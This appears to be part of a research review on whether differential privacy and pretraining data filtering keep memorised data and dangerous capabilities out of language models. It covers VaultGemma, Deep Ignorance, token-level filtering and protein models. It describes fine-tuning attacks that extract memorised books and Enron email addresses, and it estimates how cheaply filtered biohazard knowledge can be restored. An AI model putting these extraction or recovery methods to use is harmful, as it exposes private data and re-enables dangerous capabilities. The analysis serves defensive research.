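These results are for the more effective of two fine-tuning datasets. The other gave 4.27%, 4.8% and 0.12%. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues searched 9 terabytes of public text for matches to the models' output. They will have missed any copied text that wasn't in that collection. They also excluded passages from the fine-tuning data, so the models must have learned the copied text before fine-tuning.

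The Llama result is harder to interpret. Llama 2 without chat training produced 4.11% copied text, so fine-tuning restored only about a third of that. Chat training may have erased the rest, or a better attack might recover it.

OpenAI has since replaced these models, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that extraction was still a risk for commercial models tested in August and September 2025, despite their safeguards.

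### Training on harmless material

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text that doesn't resemble the fine-tuning data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers to about a thousand obscure factual questions, none involving an email address. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees. They excluded addresses that follow from a person's name by a simple rule, such as firstname.lastname.

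| Model | Addresses recalled, before → after | Refusals (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 86.3 → 81.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 → 27 | 12.9 → 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 8.8 → 8.8 |

After the training, DeepSeek recalled more than twice as many addresses as before but refused exactly as often. The training must have made the addresses easier to retrieve, and a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change.

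The size of the effect is less certain. Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model at the point in training where it recalled the most addresses, which makes the effect look larger. As a control, they invented 100 addresses, and the models never produced any of them. But the invented addresses ended in arbitrary numbers, which probably made them harder to guess than real ones, so the models might still have become better at guessing real addresses.

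Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ran a better control. They used two copies of a small model, GPT-2 Medium, only one of which had trained on the 100 email addresses in the test. Further training on unrelated text had made that copy worse at recalling them. The researchers then fine-tuned it without using any real addresses, and applied the same weight changes to the other copy. The copy that had seen the addresses went from 42 correct to 63, while the other stayed at 13. The improvement therefore depended on what the model had seen before, and the fine-tuning hadn't taught it the addresses or made it better at guessing.

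Across six models, this fine-tuning recovered between 6 and 21 more addresses out of 100. It was much less effective when Li and colleagues paired names with random strings, so it seems to need some pattern linking the name to the answer. It also recovered almost nothing after they applied an unlearning method. That is weak evidence that unlearning deletes information, because Deeb and Roger recovered most of their unlearned facts by retraining on real ones. At the milder of the two unlearning settings, the model could still give 71 of the addresses without any fine-tuning.

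### The dispute over books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, claim the largest recovery of text. They fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full prose and report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They could measure every stage for Llama 3.1 405B. The original model reproduced 92% of a test book, chat training reduced this to between 10.5% and 24.5% depending on the book, and fine-tuning raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

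Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text, and that the longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are genuine. But Cooper objects to the coverage figures. Liu and colleagues counted a word as covered if it fell in a matching run of five or more words in any of 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a capable model could reconstruct many short phrases from the summary alone.

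One of the paper's experiments supports this objection. GPT-4o's output covered 6.3% of *The Handmaid's Tale* before fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on artificial stories, but the longest copied run stayed at 18 words, so no passage would count as extraction by the usual standard. Cooper proposes repeating the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, since any coverage of those books would have to be a false positive.

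A later version of the paper breaks the figures down by length of run. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of this, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. If only the runs of 50 words or more are counted, the models reproduced roughly 3% of the average book. Some results were far higher, such as the 69% of *Coraline* that GPT-4o reproduced in runs of that length.

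The attack was also expensive and required a copy of the book to write the summaries. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. These requirements matter for the copyright claims, because nobody would pay that much for scattered pieces of books they already had. They matter less for whether chat training removes memorised text, since even a few long passages show that it doesn't always.

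### VaultGemma's test and what it missed

In Google's memorisation test, VaultGemma completed none of about a million training samples from their first 50 tokens, even when the test allowed up to 10% of the continuation to differ. According to the *VaultGemma* report, every ordinary Gemma model repeated some text, though newer models repeated less than older ones. Newer training methods can't explain VaultGemma's result, because Google trained it with the older methods from Gemma 2.

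Google chose the samples evenly from across its training data, so most of the passages probably appear only once, and language models rarely memorise such text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They again gave the model the first 50 tokens. The table shows the percentage of passages each model completed.

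| Model | Exact | Less than 10% different | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 18.2 | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | 21.2 | not reported |

VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 2 2B. Some of this difference may not be due to privacy. Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more, while Llama 3.2 1B was trained on different data.

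A more serious weakness is that Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues don't know how often the model was trained on these passages, or whether it was trained on all of them. They also didn't test similar passages that were not in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses such passages to decide how strong a match must be before it counts as memorisation. Without them, some of the 7.6% could be text that any good model would predict, such as standard computer code. But guessing can't explain every match, because in one case VaultGemma completed the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of effectively random characters.

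Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 simple prompts asking for contact details, and two of the answers matched real people. They say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation.

These findings are consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. If a passage appears in five sequences, the bound for all five has an ε of 10 instead of 2. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a completion that would otherwise have had a one-in-a-million chance could then have a chance of about 2%. For a passage that appears in hundreds of sequences, the bound is too weak to exclude anything. Together, Google's result and the later one suggest that VaultGemma memorises repeated text but little or no text that appeared only once in its training data.

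### After fine-tuning

Chat models also seemed to have memorised very little until researchers fine-tuned them, so the obvious next step is to fine-tune VaultGemma and test it again for memorised text. Neither Google nor Diwan and colleagues report doing this. The result would matter because Google's page for VaultGemma recommends the model as a base for custom models that are "private by design".

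A long passage from a single training sequence has a provably tiny chance of being recovered, even after fine-tuning, which is a form of post-processing. There is no comparable guarantee for text that chat training hides.

The guarantee is much weaker for information that people can guess. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model that had never seen the addresses still got 13% of them right. Suppose a developer had trained the other model with ε = 2, and each address appeared in only one sequence. Differential privacy would allow the error rate to fall by a factor of 7.4, from 87% to about 12%, so the model could get about 88% right after fine-tuning. Without this protection, the model that had seen the addresses reached 63% in the experiment. An ε of 2 would therefore not have ruled out a leak of that size, although in practice a private model would probably leak much less than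 the bound allows.

### Is VaultGemma too weak to memorise?

Low capability alone doesn't prevent memorisation, although a model that learns less in general might also memorise less. VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, and when Nasr and colleagues had the largest GPT-2 write a billion tokens, they found more than 165,000 different copied passages of 50 tokens.

This doesn't settle the matter, because they didn't use Google's test, and the choice of prompt makes a large difference. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied three models whose training data is public. The models copied a passage of at least 50 tokens in at most 0.03% of their outputs when prompted with ordinary sentences, and in 0.14% to 0.52% when prompted with the openings of training documents. With no prompt, they often copied about as much as with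 the document openings, but most of it was duplicated material such as software licences and templates. The passages from GPT-2 may be largely this kind of material, which VaultGemma also repeats.

These models had no chat training, so their low rate for ordinary sentences suggests that a model may rarely copy text in normal use even if nobody has trained it to hold back. This also affects how we should read the results for chat models.

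A fair comparison would need two models of the same size with the same training data, one trained with differential privacy and the other trained normally and then taught to refuse. Researchers could fine-tune both in the same way and test them on passages that appeared once, many times or never. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The case for differential privacy on text that appears once rests mainly on the proof, and Google's test supports it. For widely repeated text, which dangerous knowledge resembles more closely, the proof guarantees little, and the only direct evidence is a reduction of about 30%, which other differences between the models may partly explain.

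## Would differential privacy keep a dangerous capability out of a model?

Differential privacy would not reliably keep a dangerous capability out of a model. It hides what one record contributes but lets the model learn what many records have in common, and most dangerous capabilities depend on knowledge that appears in many documents. It could help with a capability that depends on a detail found in only one or two training sequences.

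### Individual and shared knowledge

When a study finds that smoking causes cancer, differential privacy protects each participant's data but leaves the finding intact. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, points out that the finding can help a smoker by prompting her to join a programme to quit. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, calls the link between smoking and lung cancer the kind of fact that differential privacy is meant to let people learn.

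Suppose a model trains on 5,000 texts that explain how to culture bacteria, such as textbooks, course notes and product manuals. If the developer removes any one of them, the model still learns the technique from the others. The technique is therefore like the finding about smoking, and a good private training method should preserve it. A developer who wants to keep the technique out of the model needs a method that prevents the model from learning it from any of the texts.

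Some dangerous knowledge is much rarer. Published instructions may leave out a step that most people get wrong, and perhaps only one thesis explains it. If that explanation appears in a single training sequence, VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 covers it, and training on the sequence can make the model at most about 7.4 times as likely to give the explanation. This limit could matter because a novice may fail for lack of one detail. But a capable model might work out the step from general principles, which the guarantee doesn't prevent. The adversary might also find the thesis, especially if the developer got it from the public web.

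### How the guarantee weakens for groups

The guarantee for one record implies a weaker one for several, a property called group privacy. To prove it, add k records to a dataset one at a time. Each addition can multiply an outcome's probability by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. The later additions also multiply the δs from the earlier ones, so the total is

Pr[outcome with the k records] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[outcome without them] + δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

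The group's ε is therefore k times as large as the original, and its δ grows roughly as e^(kε). Vadhan rounds the group's δ up to k × e^(kε) × δ. The table uses the unrounded formula for VaultGemma. Its last column shows the highest chance the bound allows, with the sequences, for an outcome that would have a one-in-a-million chance without them.

| Sequences | Group ε | Group δ | Highest chance of the outcome |
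|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 6 | 12 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | no limit |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | no limit |
| 13 | 26 | more than 1 | no limit |

At 13 sequences, δ exceeds 1 and the bound excludes nothing. Even a procedure that published all 13 sequences would satisfy it. Vadhan's rounded version reaches this point at 11. Twelve sequences, the most for which the bound excludes anything, contain around 9,000 words, about the length of one long review article. For unlikely outcomes, the bound stops being informative after six sequences.

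### Better accounting for groups

The generic bound is pessimistic because it uses only one pair of ε and δ and ignores how the training algorithm works. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates the group's privacy loss directly, using a tool from *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023). When a program draws each record independently, a batch usually contains few or no members of a group, and the direct method accounts for how likely each count is.

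The difference can be large. Ganesh considered a run of 2,000 steps in which each record had a 1% chance of entering each batch, with a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A standard software tool based on the generic bound returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, partly because it needed values of δ too small for the computer to handle. With the direct method, ε stayed finite and grew roughly in proportion to group size, even at values near 50.

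Google published no privacy figures for groups of sequences in VaultGemma's training data. A direct calculation would probably show useful protection for somewhat more than a dozen sequences, but could not show it for a thousand. Suppose an observer sees every noisy update and knows what every sequence outside a group of a thousand contributed. In the worst case, the thousand sequences all pull the model in the same direction with the maximum permitted strength, C. Training used each sequence about four times, so the group shifts the sum of the updates by about 4,100 × C. The noise partly cancels out over 100,000 steps, and its standard deviation in the sum is only about 194 × C. The shift is 21 times as large, so the observer would practically never be wrong about whether the group was present.

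For 100 sequences, the shift is about two standard deviations, and the observer would be wrong about 15% of the time. For a dozen, this attack does little better than guessing, although a stronger one might do better. Auditors can also test by experiment how well a model protects secrets shared by a small group. Mitchell and colleagues point out that inserting several copies of each canary measures this, and they used up to 30.

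### Protecting a thousand sequences

A developer can also start from the group guarantee and work backwards. By the generic bound, protecting any 1,000 sequences jointly at ε = 2 requires ε = 0.002 for each one. Keeping the group's δ at VaultGemma's level also requires a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each sequence.

To protect groups of 1,000 sequences, VaultGemma's noise multiplier would have to rise from 0.61 to roughly 40 at the same batch size and number of steps. Larger batches wouldn't help, because doubling the batch size also doubles each sequence's chance of being in a batch. At this level of protection the noise then has to double too, and the average gradient stays just as noisy. Protecting groups of 1,000 is therefore about as hard as training privately on a thousandth of the data, which for VaultGemma would be 12.7 million sequences. For 10 million records and ε = 4, McKenna and colleagues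 estimated that more compute stops helping much once the model has about 49 million parameters, a twentieth of VaultGemma's size.

A thousand sequences is only about eight books' worth of text, and the web contains far more than that on most hazardous subjects. The guarantee would also cover every group of 1,000 sequences, whatever their subject, so if the training data had only 1,000 sequences about a harmless subject such as beekeeping, the model could learn almost nothing specific to it.

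The lecture notes *Properties of DP* (2021) use group privacy to explain why the output of a procedure with ε far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, barely depends on its data. If a developer keeps enlarging the protected group, the guarantee will eventually prevent the model from learning any subject, dangerous or not.

### How often a fact must recur

When the privacy bound for a group is too weak to rule out learning, the model may still have learned nothing from the group. Ramesh and colleagues tested how many times a fact has to appear before a privately trained model learns it. They invented 30 facts about fictional places, such as the capital of Zephyria, so the model couldn't have learned them already. In each pass through the data, five facts appeared once, five appeared three times, and the others appeared 7, 15, 30 or 60 times. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes, starting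 either from the pretrained model or from random weights. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 and ε = 6 it learned none.

For the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, the paper gives two thresholds, 30 repetitions in one sentence and 7 in another. Seven is probably right, because the paper contrasts it with 30 for the model that started from random weights. Either way, noise too weak to give any meaningful privacy guarantee was enough to stop the model from learning rare facts.

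The threshold of 60 wouldn't apply to a model like VaultGemma. It came from a training set of only 580 sentences, so a fact that appeared 60 times made up about a tenth of the data. The batches held 64 sentences on average, far too few to overcome the noise. VaultGemma, with its much larger batches, learned enough at ε = 2 to answer 11% of the questions on a general knowledge test. Even a small ε therefore doesn't stop a model from learning facts if the dataset is large and the facts are common enough.

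The experiment shows that noise can suppress knowledge well beyond what the proof guarantees. For 60 copies of a fact at ε = 13, the generic bound gives a group ε of about 800, which is too large to rule anything out, yet the model didn't learn the fact. Private training might suppress dangerous facts in the same way, but the support for this would be experimental rather than a proof. Ramesh and colleagues also measured only the models' answers to prompts, and didn't fine-tune the models afterwards to see whether the facts could be recovered.

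The noise also suppresses harmless facts. For the GPT-J experiment, Ramesh and colleagues deliberately chose AI articles with overlapping topics, including three pages related to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so that a private model could learn the same information from several records. But the overlap didn't help at ε = 8. Whether a private model loses a fact depends mainly on how rare the fact is, and rare facts aren't necessarily dangerous. The treatment for an uncommon disease may appear in fewer documents than a well-known way to break into a network.

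### Leftover knowledge and new teaching

An adversary can recover a capability by extracting what the model retained from its training data, or by teaching the model the capability again with other material. Differential privacy limits what the adversary can gain from the protected records, but not what the adversary can teach the model with other material.

Differential privacy's guarantee survives post-processing, so it still applies when an adversary prompts or fine-tunes the private model. Prompts that would almost never work on a model trained without the protected data will also rarely work on the private model. But if fine-tuning on a laboratory manual works half the time on a model that never saw the protected data, the bound can't guarantee a lower success rate on the private model. With ε = 2, it allows a rate of up to 93%, because the failure rate can fall by a factor of 7.4, from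 50% to about 7%.

The protected data therefore can't make success after, say, 500 steps of fine-tuning much more likely than it would be without that data. But if 500 steps can teach the capability to a model with no knowledge of it, they may well be enough for the private model too.

The model trained without the protected data is still trained on every other document, and it may be able to work out a dangerous technique from ordinary chemistry or programming. This is not a leak under the definition of differential privacy.

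### Protecting a whole subject

Since the problem comes from protecting one sequence at a time, a developer might try to protect a whole subject as a single unit. Researchers already use larger units for privacy. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) observes that groups of very different sizes share secrets, such as a company credit card that more than a hundred employees use. So a single record is often the wrong unit even for personal information.

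*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to protect all of one user's text. The developer can limit each user to k records and apply the group bound, or average the gradients from each user's records and treat the average as one contribution. With the second method, a user with 500 messages has no more influence than a user with five.

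The same method could in principle treat all the text on one subject as the contribution of a single user. But the method works for users because there are many of them and a model can learn what they have in common. If a developer divided the training data into 1,000 subjects and protected each one, the model could learn grammar, which all the subjects share. It could learn little about chemistry or anything else that only a few subjects cover.

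The developer could avoid this by protecting only the hazardous subjects. That would require a rule for identifying passages on those subjects, including paraphrases, translations and passages that are harmless by themselves. The developer would also have to decide how to treat a textbook chapter that is useful for both vaccines and weapons. Some work on proofs of removal defines the target as a distribution of data instead of a list of documents.

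*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) describes the closest existing method. It is designed to protect secrets such as social security numbers, which may appear in many records. The guarantee compares a model trained on the original text with one trained on the same text with a blank marker in place of the secrets. It can cover one secret, a list of them, or every secret in the dataset at once.

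Training works as follows:

1. The program keeps the first copy of any repeated sentence and blanks out the others.
2. A filter blanks out everything it recognises as secret.
3. A second, more cautious filter picks out any sentence that might still contain a secret.
4. The program uses DP-SGD for the sentences with blanks or possible secrets, and ordinary training for the rest.

A secret that the first filter finds has an ε of 0, because the model is never trained on it. The group bound only has to cover the secrets that the filter missed. Suppose the secrets are 1,000 hazardous passages and the filter finds 99% of them. Ten remain, and an ε of 0.2 for each gives a joint ε of 2. Without the filter, each passage would need an ε of 0.002 for the same joint ε. If there are 100,000 hazardous passages, the same filter misses 1,000, and the developer again needs an ε of 0.002 for each.

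The second filter has to be nearly perfect, because a passage that both filters miss goes through ordinary training with no protection. A developer without such a filter has to use DP-SGD on all the training data. Zhao and colleagues note that even people often disagree about which parts of a text are sensitive. They tested their method on dialogues, where a secret is usually a short text such as a name or an address. A hazardous subject has much less definite boundaries, and removing repeated sentences doesn't help when hundreds of authors explain the same technique in their own words.

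This example also shows why differential privacy is a poor fit for dangerous knowledge. A hospital uses it to learn from patients' records without exposing any individual patient. A developer worried about biological weapons usually does not want the model to learn from weapons material at all. If they can identify that material, they can delete it, which gives an ε of 0 for the deleted passages and requires no noise. Differential privacy would then be useful only for material they missed, and only if there was very little of it.

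## Does leaving hazardous material out of training do better?

Deleting a document before pretraining removes its influence completely, but nobody has proved that filtering removes a capability, which the model may learn from other text. Data filtering therefore provides no training-time guarantee about capabilities, and researchers have to judge it by attacking filtered models. In most of their experiments, filtering has withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning has, but an adversary with suitable data can still undo it for very little money.

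### A filter in two stages

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce language models that know little about biological threats. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that belong to WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter works as follows:

1. A language model reads hazardous papers and lists technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text.
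2. A program searches every training document for those terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
3. A classifier, a small model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimates how likely each remaining document is to be hazardous. The program deletes those above a threshold.

Searching for words takes little compute, and the classifier runs on only the remaining 8%, so the whole procedure added less than 1% to training compute. A developer can also skip the classifier and delete every document with two listed terms.

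The amount of material removed depends heavily on the threshold. When the program deleted only documents that the classifier considered more likely hazardous than not, it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The team mostly used a much stricter rule, deleting any document that the classifier gave at least about a 1% chance of being hazardous, because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones.

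They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using different filters. The table shows percentage scores for three of them. Guessing would give 25 on both biology tests.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, one answer at a time | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
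| Terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Terms, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The team used two biology tests because multiple-choice questions contain clues to their answers. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. For one test, the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other is a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version, but scored 10 points above guessing on the multiple-choice version, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. They either kept some knowledge or used clues that the team had missed.

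The filters barely changed the general scores, but O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering did no damage to subjects unrelated to biology. A filter that deletes one document in twelve, each for containing two technical terms, will also delete a lot of ordinary biology.

### Deep Ignorance under attack

To test tamper resistance, the team fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers themselves. They made two passes through the papers, or about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights.

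The filtered models resisted throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they outperformed defences applied after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. One of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This makes sense if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the filtered models never had. However, the measured resistance is not a guarantee, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the measurement itself in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

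Filtering doesn't help when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text may not need the model. This is less reassuring if the model is more capable, because it could explain a difficult paper to a novice and combine it with others. They also see a use for this weakness in closed models, where a provider could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

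In addition to filtering, the team trained models on hazardous papers that another model had rewritten with false information. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the real questions, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without knowing any rare facts, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data.

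### Removing tokens instead of documents

GPT-2 learned some French although its developers had trained it on English web pages, because some of the pages contained French phrases. A filter that works on whole documents has to either delete such a page or leave the phrase in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving biology, the most closely related subject.

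The experiments compared two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the original. Removal was more effective, although it leaves gaps in the text.

Labelling billions of tokens by hand would be impossible, so the researchers used an existing tool that breaks a model's activations down into recognisable concepts. They labelled tokens that strongly activated several medical concepts, trained a small classifier on these labels, and ran it on the training data. The classifier learned to label whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not just the obviously medical word.

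Their most striking result is a "7,000-fold compute slowdown" on medicine for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text and calculated that an ordinary model could do equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. If both models follow the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters. Filtering whole documents gave only about a 30-fold slowdown.

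The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model in the main series. That model had 61 million parameters and, by the same rule, used about 1/870 of the largest model's compute. Other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its written answers to common health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct.

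A 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned. An adversary doesn't need 7,000 times as much fine-tuning to undo it, because the model still has grammar, general knowledge and most of its biology to build on. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs activations on hazardous text. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many tokens as RMU, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

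Token filtering slightly weakened the model in biology and had no visible effect on other non-medical subjects. When both methods did equal damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. But it needs accurate labels, and when the researchers deliberately flipped a small share of them, the slowdown shrank sharply. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more tokens, but the model then loses some general ability.

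Developers can also train a filtered model to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Training against the deleted material

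A developer who has collected hazardous documents to delete them can also use them to push the model away from the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20% of a training set. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they trained the model for one step to predict the most medical documents worse. They kept separate running averages of past gradients for the two kinds of step, because sharing the averages badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

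The table compares methods on models with about one billion parameters. The third and fourth columns show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The ideal method would raise the loss a lot for medicine and only a little for biology. The last column shows how much medical text an adversary needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

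| Method | What it does | Medicine | Biology | Tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Deletes medical documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | Deletes medical tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and RMU | Unlearns after pretraining | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering and suppression | Trains against medicine during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

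Recovering the hazardous capability took 2.09 million training tokens after suppression, 20 times as many as after document filtering, and the model lost little more of its biology knowledge. Even so, that is only 0.01% of the tokens the model was pretrained on, and at this size the attack would take less than a minute on one modern chip.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The models differ in size and subject, but how recovery was measured probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi compared models fine-tuned on PubMed with an unfiltered model that wasn't, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning the style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi kept training their two largest suppressed models after these had matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text, and both stayed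 worse at medical questions than models with document filtering alone. By the end, token filtering had caught up with suppression on those questions.

### Viruses and protein models

Developers of biological AI models already use filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Biological models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and the companies and universities that develop them usually publish the weights.

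Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well this works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden letters in protein sequences, where each letter stands for an amino acid. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data.

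Filtering had more effect on larger models. One test measures how well a model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein correlates with laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with a filter that removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

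Filtering did almost no damage to harmless knowledge. The loss on non-viral proteins changed by less than 0.01, and the largest filtered models became slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch. Viral proteins may be easier to separate from the rest of biology than hazardous text is from ordinary science.

But the effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the damage to the largest model's predictions of viral sequences. On mutations in the influenza family, filtering lowered the correlation by only 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average effect could conclude that the filter had worked on viruses that it hardly affected.

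Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, to predict viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. At $4 an hour, this cost between $47 and $79. Recovering the ability to rank mutations took about a third as much compute. The fine-tuned models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

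An adversary may not need the viral data to recover part of the ability. When the team fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training.

### What it would cost to undo Deep Ignorance

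Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The four attacks in that paper took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so they estimated that one attack that changes all the weights would take close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Calculating the compute as six operations per parameter per token gives about the same number of chip-hours.

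The estimate covers only the cost of computing for an adversary who already has a suitable set of hazardous papers and knows how to fine-tune a language model. It also assumes that 10,000 steps are enough. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that point, so a full recovery might take longer, but even ten times as many steps would cost only $500.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can run several thousand, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting the data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an adversary might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get expert help. An adversary could spend less than that, because the papers in the biology set came from PubMed, so the cost was probably in choosing them and writing the questions. But the truly dangerous details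 may be harder to collect than the WMDP data, which is a fairly harmless stand-in for them. Data is not an obstacle for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public.

Filtering therefore protects best when the hazardous data is hard to get, and Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to that data or to the models.

### Do larger models resist better?

Across the studies, filtering reduces knowledge of the filtered subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. A large model ordinarily learns a great deal about a subject from specialised text, and a model trained without that text misses all of it.

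Two studies disagree about how model size affects the fine-tuning needed to recover what was left out of training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that the fine-tuning needed, as a share of pretraining tokens, rose with model size, and they note that this contradicts the earlier result.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much training data each team used. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on 315 billion tokens. If recovery took the same number of tokens at every model size, that number as a share of training tokens would fall with size in the first study and stay constant in the second.

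The increase in the protein study is also unclear at the top of the range. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, which alone would raise the total to between 17 and 19 × 10¹⁸. The adversary clearly needed more compute for the larger model, but may not have needed more data. The team also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

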